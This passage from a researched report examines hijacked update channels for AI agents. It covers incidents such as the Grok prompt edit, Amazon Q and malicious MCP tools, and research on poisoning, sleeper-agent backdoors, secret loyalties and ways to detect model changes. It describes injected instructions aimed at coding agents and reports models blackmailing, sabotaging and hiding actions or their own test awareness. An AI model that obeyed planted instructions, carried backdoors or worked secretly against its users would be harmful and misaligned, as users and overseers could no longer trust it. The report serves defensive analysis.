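Some other attacks on agents that year did not alter the suppliers' releases. In February, researchers at VirusTotal reported malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. In October, the security company Forever Security described a file in a Downloads folder containing written instructions meant to get OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* that TeamPCP's malware also plants or alters files in hidden project folders that AI coding assistants use. An outsider can therefore influence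 an agent even when its supplier has delivered the right files.

### What the attackers changed

| Product | What changed | How the change got in | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Instructions | Someone got round xAI's review process | Anyone who used the reply bot on X |
| Amazon Q | Surrounding code, carrying an instruction to the assistant | Access token with excessive rights | Anyone who installed version 1.84.0 |
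| postmark-mcp | Tool | The developer published it | Users among the 1,643 downloads |
| LiteLLM | Surrounding code | Stolen publishing credentials | Anyone who fetched the newest version in about 40 minutes |
| Mistral AI's Python package | Surrounding code | Part of an attack on more than 170 packages | Anyone who fetched version 2.4.6 |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | Surrounding code | Stolen credential for the delivery server | At most 5,000 users |

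Four of the six cases involved code surrounding the model, and three of those were ordinary malware attacks that could have come through any popular program. The Grok and Amazon Q cases are more specific to AI because in both, someone tried to redirect a working model by giving it new instructions, though only the Grok edit succeeded.

Who can investigate also depends on which part of the product was changed. Code and tools reach users as files, so Koi could find the extra line in postmark-mcp without the developer's help. The Grok edit was on xAI's servers, where outsiders could not inspect it.

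### Why no altered weights have come to light

No public report describes an attacker altering a model's weights and delivering them to users through the supplier's channel. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o overly flattering did change the model's weights, but that was the company's own mistake.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the most advanced models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise" and that attackers were targeting the libraries, connectors and add-ons around them. Google makes such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the known cases fit it. Coker reports that by September the group had also seen extortionists steal models, prompts and source code from companies in several industries. Stealing a model doesn't necessarily let an attacker replace the one customers use, because that requires permission to change files, not just read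 them. But the thefts show that some attackers have reached the places where companies keep their models.

Attackers may have had easier options than training a model further to change its behaviour in a particular way and testing the result. They can sell stolen credentials immediately. The Grok case also suggests that someone who wants a model to promote a view can largely achieve this by editing its instructions.

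Someone may also have altered a model's weights without anyone finding out. Users of a hosted model have no file to check. People who download weights can check the file's hash, but a changed hash won't raise suspicion if the supplier has announced a new version, and nobody can read the new weights as a programmer reads source code. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for weights than for ordinary programs, which investigators can disassemble and read.

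### How far the suppliers' accounts can be trusted

The six incidents show that instructions, tools and surrounding code can all be altered on their way to users, but they are too few to establish how often this happens or which part is most at risk.

Much of the evidence comes from the suppliers. Outsiders could examine the malicious files in the Amazon Q, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM cases, but they have only xAI's account of how Grok's prompt changed, and mostly Cursor's account of how attackers reached its marketplace. Like SolarWinds, these companies have reasons to make an incident look small. AWS's change of wording is a mild example. Customers might not have learned of the Amazon Q incident that day if the intruder hadn't contacted a journalist.

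xAI's use of "unauthorised" is especially hard to check. If a manager had approved the edit and the company later disowned it, users would have seen the same replies and might have read the same statement. Nothing public indicates that this happened, but the records that could rule it out belong to xAI.

As with other hijacked updates, the known attacks tend to be clumsy. Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, and LiteLLM's malware crashed computers. Routine checking did catch postmark-mcp, which Koi's scanner flagged because a new version behaved differently from earlier ones. Koi says its scanner caught the change immediately, but the package seems to have stayed on npm for up to a week after the malicious version came out.

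## Experiments on hidden changes to AI models

Researchers have altered the weights of many AI models to study the effects. They usually plant a backdoor by training a model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or name.

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors in language models could persist through safety training, the further training meant to make a model harmless. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. A supplier therefore can't assume that its usual safety training will remove a backdoor that an intruder or employee has planted.

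### How many poisoned documents it takes

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can try to poison this collection by adding documents designed to change what the model learns. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

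Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and each one's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

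Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker, so the researchers also tried more targeted backdoors. They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

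A supplier altering its own model does not need to keep the number of documents small. The finding matters more for outsiders who can publish web pages, and for a contractor or employee who writes training examples, because one person could easily produce 250 documents.

It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive until a product's release. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training, and they consider the earlier evidence inconclusive, partly because Hubinger and colleagues did not insert their backdoors during pretraining.

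### Training data that looks harmless by itself

A company might check a batch of training data by fine-tuning a test model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data can pass a check like this and still create a backdoor once the company mixes it with clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, none of which contained any German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these answers never replied in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

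This works because a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to them. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so those examples don't show which of the two goes with German. Without the clean examples, the model tends to connect German with the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task but not the name, and they don't come from the German-speaking source, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

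Clarke and colleagues express this as a formula for how much of the trait appears when someone uses the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

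The formula reproduces the general pattern but does not explain why one model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it.

A similar experiment used examples of an assistant cheating to pass a grading script, each with a system prompt asking it to cheat. Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate reached 15.7% under the same system prompt but only 4.5% under an ordinary one. The 15.7% is the average of each run's worst point during training, so it probably overstates how the finished models behaved.

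Like the xz backdoor, these backdoors need two parts, but here the second part is ordinary clean data, which a company might add without the attacker's help. The researchers suggest removing names, templates and other features that identify the data's source before mixing it, but they have not tested this. Their language models were small, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, and they did not study pretraining.

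### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible amount of testing will find. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

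One of their methods works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, as code signing does. The altered model checks the small details of its input for a hidden signature and, if the signature is valid, gives the answer the attacker chose. Without the key, a tester can't find any input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge signatures and that the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. It does not cover an auditor who opens the model and finds the part that checks signatures.

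With other backdoors, as with Thompson's compiler, everything an auditor can read looks legitimate, even the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. To distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve, such as finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

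This stronger result applies only to two simple types of model, those that use a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It does not establish that someone could do the same to the large language models behind AI agents. Still, it means that no one can promise that an auditor with full access to a model will find a backdoor in every case.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to make such backdoors harmless without finding them. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or require proof that the trainer had chosen them fairly. That might suit a bank that specifies how to train its model, but people who subscribe to an AI agent don't choose the supplier's training method.

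Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison training data does not get this protection. Suppose the attacker used 1,000 examples, labelled as triggers or non-triggers, to teach a model a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with 1,000 such examples can repeat that training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker could not have taught it to the model either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

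The defence still requires labelled examples of the trigger, which a defender who suspects nothing won't have. Kaneko also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. A supplier can do both, so the result offers more reassurance against outsiders who poison data than against a dishonest supplier.

### Checking whether a service has changed its model

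To check for hidden changes, people who use a hosted model can compare its answers with earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy. A single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two large sets of answers to the same prompts and tests whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

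Their preferred test counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment. Suppose that, when asked for a colour, the trusted copy always answers "blue" and the service always answers "grey". Two copies of "blue" match in four positions, as do two copies of "grey", but "blue" and "grey" match in none. The test adds the average match within each set and subtracts twice the average match between the sets, which gives 4 + 4 − 0 = 8. If both always answered "blue", the result would be 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate each time to see how large a difference chance could produce.

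With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting a changed model, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The changes included compressing the weights to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the output. The test also had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. This held even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a change in a model's values might also show up in its answers on unrelated topics.

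The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, so the differences don't imply bad intentions, but only two of the nine had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and state that the company did not see the results before publication.

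*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered two sets of exam questions differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

The main difficulty in testing an AI agent is finding something to compare it with. Llama's weights are public, but a user of a closed model would have to rely on answers saved before the suspected change. Suppliers also update their models for good reasons, so the test would often detect a real difference without showing whether the agent's values had changed. With a 5% false alarm rate, someone who tested an unchanged model every month would also have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

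A dishonest supplier could also give the altered model only to chosen accounts, as the Notepad++ attackers sent their malicious installer only to chosen users. Tests run from any other account would then not detect the change.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it is working on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description contains real information, but some statements in the description may still be false.

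The Anthropic researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also tried the method on a model that had deliberately been made misaligned. AI agents that could read the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with the model than agents that could not, and they sometimes succeeded without seeing its training data.

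That last result matters for outside auditors, because a supplier might provide its weights but not its data. But in that test, there was certainly a problem to find. An auditor of a commercial agent would have to decide whether there was one, and when to stop looking.

Access to a model's internals is becoming more important because its written answers and reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted towards inspecting activations directly, partly for this reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Users of these hosted models see only what the models write, so the evidence available to them is getting weaker.

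### How reliably a supplier can change a model's values

A supplier may fully control a model's training and still fail to instill the values it wants. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

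Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas, improved the test results as much as training on dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit. A supplier could therefore honestly announce that it had corrected a model's values when it had mainly corrected the model's behaviour on the supplier's own test.

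Even the methods that worked depended on details. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character and did not cover everything the model might do.

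Other methods had broader effects. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training. But Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic did not want this behaviour and had strong reasons to prevent it.

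*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers evidence that such changes are getting easier. In the study, AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods reduced the misbehaviour and worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

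Researchers already had good tests for these problems, so the agents could see whether each attempt had helped. No comparable test exists for whether an agent puts its user's interests first in every situation. But someone with a measurable harmful aim, such as getting an agent to recommend one company's products more often, could perhaps use the same process, though Chen and colleagues did not try this.

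The difficulty of changing an agent's values broadly also protects users only partly. A supplier that wants a trustworthy agent needs it to behave well in situations nobody has thought of, but someone who wants to exploit the agent may need to change only one kind of decision, and might prefer a narrow change because fewer people would notice it.

### How far the results apply to commercial agents

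The experiments on poisoned data used models with at most 13 billion weights, apart from the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and leading commercial models are much more capable. Size alone is not a reason to dismiss the results, because the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as Souly and colleagues' models grew, and Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. But neither finding shows what would happen in a company's full training process, which has several stages and its own tests.

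The planted behaviours were also simple. A model that switches to German does the same thing in every conversation, while an agent that secretly favoured its supplier would have to recognise when the supplier's interests were at stake and act on them plausibly. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as acting maliciously in particular situations, would require more poisoned data. The experiments on Claude are closer to commercial practice because they used versions of models that Anthropic had sold, but they were meant to make those models behave better.

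Detection may be harder with a working agent than in these studies. Gao and colleagues mostly compared short continuations of Wikipedia passages, whereas an agent's answers depend on its tools, its stored memory and its user's mailbox, all of which change from day to day. A user could run the test on the bare model if the supplier allows access to it, but that would not reveal a change to the system prompt or to a tool.

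## What the attacks imply for agents whose values a supplier can rewrite

None of these experiments involved a commercial supplier's update channel, so they cannot show whether an attacker could use one to alter an agent's values, the dispositions that settle which ends, and whose interests, it serves. Together with the attacks on ordinary software, though, they support an argument with four premises:

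1. Whoever controls an update channel can change the product.
2. Outsiders, insiders and patient impostors have all captured update channels.
3. An agent's values are among the things its supplier can update.
4. The agent acts with its user's authority.

If all four are true, someone who took over one update channel could turn many agents against their users at once. This is an inference from several kinds of evidence, and nobody has reported such an attack.

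### How well the premises hold up

Long before AI agents, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote about products that suppliers can change after selling them. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, Zittrain (2008) argued that a device its maker can reprogram over a network, unlike a toaster, is more like a rented product, even if the customer has paid in full. In August 2006, a Texas court ordered the satellite TV company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the patent-infringing boxes that customers already had. EchoStar could have complied by putting one update on its server. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain was writing.

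However, an attacker may control only part of a channel. The attackers who got into Cursor's marketplace could replace an extension for Claude Code, but not the Claude model. To change an agent's values, an attacker has to reach its weights, its system prompt or the program that assembles the model's input.

All three kinds of attacker have succeeded against ordinary software. Outsiders broke into SolarWinds, a contractor redirected funds at SushiSwap, and Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the right to publish xz. Zittrain adds governments, which can order a supplier to use its own update channel. At least once, the FBI secretly ordered a carmaker to reprogram a car's built-in assistance system so that its microphones picked up conversations. In such a case, the supplier makes the change itself, so any check on who sent it will pass.

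No intruder is known to have replaced a commercial model's weights, but an outsider has influenced one model's weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The backdoor let users bypass the model's safety rules. It did not make R1 act against its users, but it shows that a supplier can unknowingly ship a model whose behaviour an outsider has changed.

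In this argument, saying that a language model has values or loyalties means only that it has a stable tendency to favour one party over another. Training can produce such a tendency. *Loyal Agents* (2026), for example, describes a method of training agents to protect the person they represent when another party could exploit what the agents reveal.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of the model Qwen-2.5 to serve a particular politician rather than the user. The models were meant to encourage extreme actions that would benefit the politician, but only when users already held extreme views. They did so in about 70% of test conversations with such users, and behaved like ordinary assistants with almost everyone else.

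Researchers call a hidden tendency like this a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger took the idea from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help those leaders seize power. A personal agent is a much less important target, but it could also appear to work normally while serving someone other than its user.

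A supplier may create such a tendency by accident. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that in July 2025 Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

How much authority an agent has depends on its user. An agent that only drafts emails can do less damage than one that sends them and pays bills. But even an agent without access to money can do harm by revealing information. If an agent negotiating a flat rental tells the landlord the most its user would pay, the user cannot take that back.

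### One shared channel or a million separate risks

Suppose a million people each have one agent, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control at some point in a year. The expected number of compromised agents is 1,000, whether the risks are independent or all the agents share one channel. But if they share a channel, many agents are likely to be compromised together.

With independent risks, the total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. With one shared channel, there is a 99.9% chance that no agents will be compromised and a 0.1% chance that all million will be. The agents could also be divided equally among several suppliers, each with its own 0.1% risk:

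| Arrangement | Expected compromises | Chance of any compromise | Chance of losing all million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million independent risks | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Effectively zero |
| One shared channel | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two suppliers | 1,000 | 0.2% | One in a million |
| Ten suppliers | 1,000 | 1% | Effectively zero |

These inputs are invented, and an attacker who captured a channel might use only a few of the agents, as the CCleaner attackers did with infected PCs. The example only shows why an average can be misleading. Banks and police can help 1,000 victims spread over a year, but probably not a million on the same afternoon. An attacker with a million agents could also do things that nobody could do with 1,000, such as emptying so many bank accounts at once that the banks ran short of cash.

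Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the US, so a single flaw could expose nearly every PC. They pointed out that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that works on all of them. Protecting against such an attack requires different kinds of computer, and they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in government or in any critical industry.

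A trade association that had opposed Microsoft during its antitrust case published the report, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who published it. That reasoning applies even more directly to update channels, because a malicious update goes straight to every customer, while the worms that worried Geer and colleagues had to spread from machine to machine.

The last two rows of the table show that with ten suppliers, at least one attack is about ten times as likely as with one, though it would reach only a tenth of the users. *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) describes this trade-off, in which diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely but does so by adding more points that can fail. The suppliers' risks may also not be independent, since several could use the same library, as many AI products use LiteLLM.

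One big supplier might also protect its channel better than ten small ones. If it reduced its risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, the expected number of compromised agents would fall to 100, and the chance of losing all one million would be ten times lower. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later gave more weight to this kind of protection, writing in *Software Monoculture* (2010) that diversity was important but that investing in the survival of existing systems was even more important.

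Organisations can also have agents from different suppliers check each other's work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends this because one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading AI company. But the essay also says that one company will probably pull far ahead, leaving no equal to check it against. Few households would run three agents, and giving all three access to the same mailbox would create three ways into it.

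### Where the comparison with ordinary software breaks down

Investigators can often find malware by looking for code that does not belong, as FireEye did when it decompiled Orion. A malicious change to a model's weights adds no foreign file, and because any retraining alters huge numbers of weights, a difference between two versions is not suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne make the same point about poisoned training data, which leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

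Lamerton and Roger tested their altered models as an outside auditor might, by questioning them and trying to trick them into revealing a hidden aim. None of the five techniques worked, even when the auditor knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor instead knew only which politician the model favoured, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Checking samples of the training data did turn up poisoned examples, but suppliers rarely show outsiders this data.

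A supplier that discovers such a change can restore earlier weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, if it knows which version is clean. Recovery is harder if the altered model helped train its successor. The LessWrong essay treats this as the earliest serious danger, because a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later ones. Thompson's compiler similarly reinfected its successors.

Selective delivery is also easier with a hosted model. Whoever controls a download server may know little more about a visitor than an internet address, but people log in to their agents, so whoever controls an agent's server knows who sent each request. They could add a sentence to one user's system prompt without sending anyone a file. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to check which model a service is running, considers a supplier that recognises published test questions and sends only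 those to the genuine model.

Values are harder to alter precisely than code, which makes an attack more difficult. The developer of postmark-mcp needed one line of code to copy every email, and it worked as intended. Training has less predictable effects, even when the aim is good. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested whether 13 leading models protected their user's secrets while still following legitimate instructions. It also tried two ways of making agents more loyal, but with both, agents that leaked less also followed fewer legitimate instructions.

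An attacker could run into similar trouble. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical attacker who trains Claude to favour North Korea's leader in conversations about the Korean peninsula and ends up with a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere. People would soon notice the wider bias. But the essay finds little evidence that such accidents will stop attackers, and Lamerton and Roger's results support this. When their training data included examples of when not to act, the models hardly ever favoured the wrong politician or acted with the wrong kind of user. Without those examples, one model made each of these mistakes in about a fifth of the relevant tests.

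This precision took Lamerton and Roger about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000 examples. The supplier's later training might also remove the change, much as a routine M.E.Doc release seems to have removed a backdoor from most customers' machines. An attacker who can edit the system prompt avoids most of these difficulties, though the result may be as clumsy as the edit to Grok.

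### Rarity, reputation and the need for updates

Hijacked updates are rare outside open-source packages. That gives an individual user a good reason not to plan for one that changes an agent's values, since unpatched flaws are probably the greater danger. It is a weaker reason for a supplier or a regulator, who has to consider what one successful attack could do to everybody.

Attackers may also have more to gain in the future. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that controlling AI systems becomes more valuable as people give them more autonomy. According to *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies*, an attacker would gain nothing valuable by taking control of a model like Claude 4 Opus, and would wait for one that could help stage a coup or corrupt its successors.

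That might explain why no such attack has come to light, but we would also see no attacks if nobody were planning any. That explanation also applies mainly to people who want political power. A thief who captured an agent with access to a bank account could profit now.

A supplier caught turning its agents against their users could also lose its reputation and most of its customers. That risk deters deliberate abuse by the company, but it doesn't deter an intruder. It gives the company a reason to keep intruders out, but Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the necessary research and engineering. M.E.Doc, for example, stayed on the market even after NotPetya.

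Reputation also restrains a supplier only if customers find out about a change, and few of the hosting companies that Gao and colleagues audited had disclosed any changes to their models. A court or government might also order a supplier to make a change that its customers would hate, and if the order was secret, customers would not know whom to blame.

The strongest objection is that an agent nobody can update keeps its flaws. In 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a hole that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many users had not installed the patch. If an agent had a flaw that let any stranger control it by sending an email, and the supplier could not fix it, every user would remain exposed.

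The argument about hijacked update channels supports limiting how much one update can change without anyone noticing, and how much an altered agent can do. It doesn't support keeping agents as they are, because freezing an agent would protect it from future hijacked updates but also prevent every future repair.

### Safeguards for agents

A supplier could limit updates by separating security fixes from changes in values, so that users can delay a change in values without missing a fix, much as AOMEI's users could have blocked its pop-ups. The supplier of an agent could install fixes to the surrounding program automatically, but announce changes to the weights or system prompt in advance and let users keep the old version for a while. This proposal is inferred from the AOMEI case and has not been tested.

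The two kinds of change overlap, because retraining a model to ignore malicious instructions in emails is a security fix that could also affect how the model treats its user's instructions. The channel for urgent fixes would also need to be technically unable to alter weights or prompts. Otherwise, an attacker could label a change in values as urgent.

Users cannot delay a change they don't know about. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers questions for judging how open a service is, such as whether it reveals which model version is running, whether it keeps records of past versions, and whether its terms let customers publish test results.

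Suppliers can also publish their system prompts and the values they intend their agents to have. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a supplier states openly, while secret ones require technical defences. Publishing prompts and values gives auditors a standard to test against, and an employee who saw a different prompt in use would have good reason to ask why. As with Grok's prompts, though, publication cannot prove what is running on the server.

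Customers can do little by themselves to confirm that everyone is getting the same model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one method that customers could use without the supplier's help. That method, Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers, cannot confirm the identity of a closed model.

Much more is possible with the supplier's help. Some processors can sign a statement of exactly which software they have loaded, which is called attestation. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype in which the server loads a model only if its weights and settings match fixed hashes. *Attestable Audit* (2026) extends attestation to secret weights. An auditor tests the weights and certifies the results together with the weights' hash, and the server then proves that it has loaded weights with that hash.

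If each user's software also checked that this hash was in a transparency log, an attacker could not secretly give one person different weights. But the same weights can behave very differently under another system prompt, so the proof has to cover the prompt too. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes logging every change to the rules that steer and filter a model's output.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove mathematically that an answer came from particular weights and hidden prompts, without revealing either. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes for each proof on models with up to 13 billion weights, which is too slow for conversation.

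Simpler signed records prove less. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme for signing the requests and answers that pass through AI services. The signatures do not show which weights produced an answer or whether there was a hidden prompt, and if the signer is malicious, they prove only who signed.

Even a perfect proof that all users have the same model would not show that the model is safe. SolarWinds' customers all received the same backdoor. But the proof would force an attacker to give the altered model to everybody, including researchers who might notice something odd, and the attacker could no longer secretly target one person. The proof would also have to account for stored memory, which is supposed to be different for each user.

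The evidence most strongly supports limiting what an agent can do alone, because such limits work however the agent was altered. WPP's divided systems limited its losses from NotPetya in a similar way. Suppose a million agents can each reach $2,000 in their users' accounts. An attacker who controlled them all could take $2 billion in a day. If each agent could spend only $50 a day without its user's approval, the attacker could take at most $50 million that day.

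These limits should be enforced outside the agent's update channel. Otherwise, an attacker could remove them with the same update that changed the agent. For example, a bank could enforce the spending limit. A second AI model that watches the first may be less dependable. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. It also recommends that governments get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test.

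Requests for approval also take up users' time, and people who receive dozens a day will probably stop reading them. They are best saved for actions that are unusual and hard to undo, such as paying a new recipient or deleting backups. Spending limits and approvals would do little against an agent that slightly slanted its advice, because users would carry out the harmful decision themselves.
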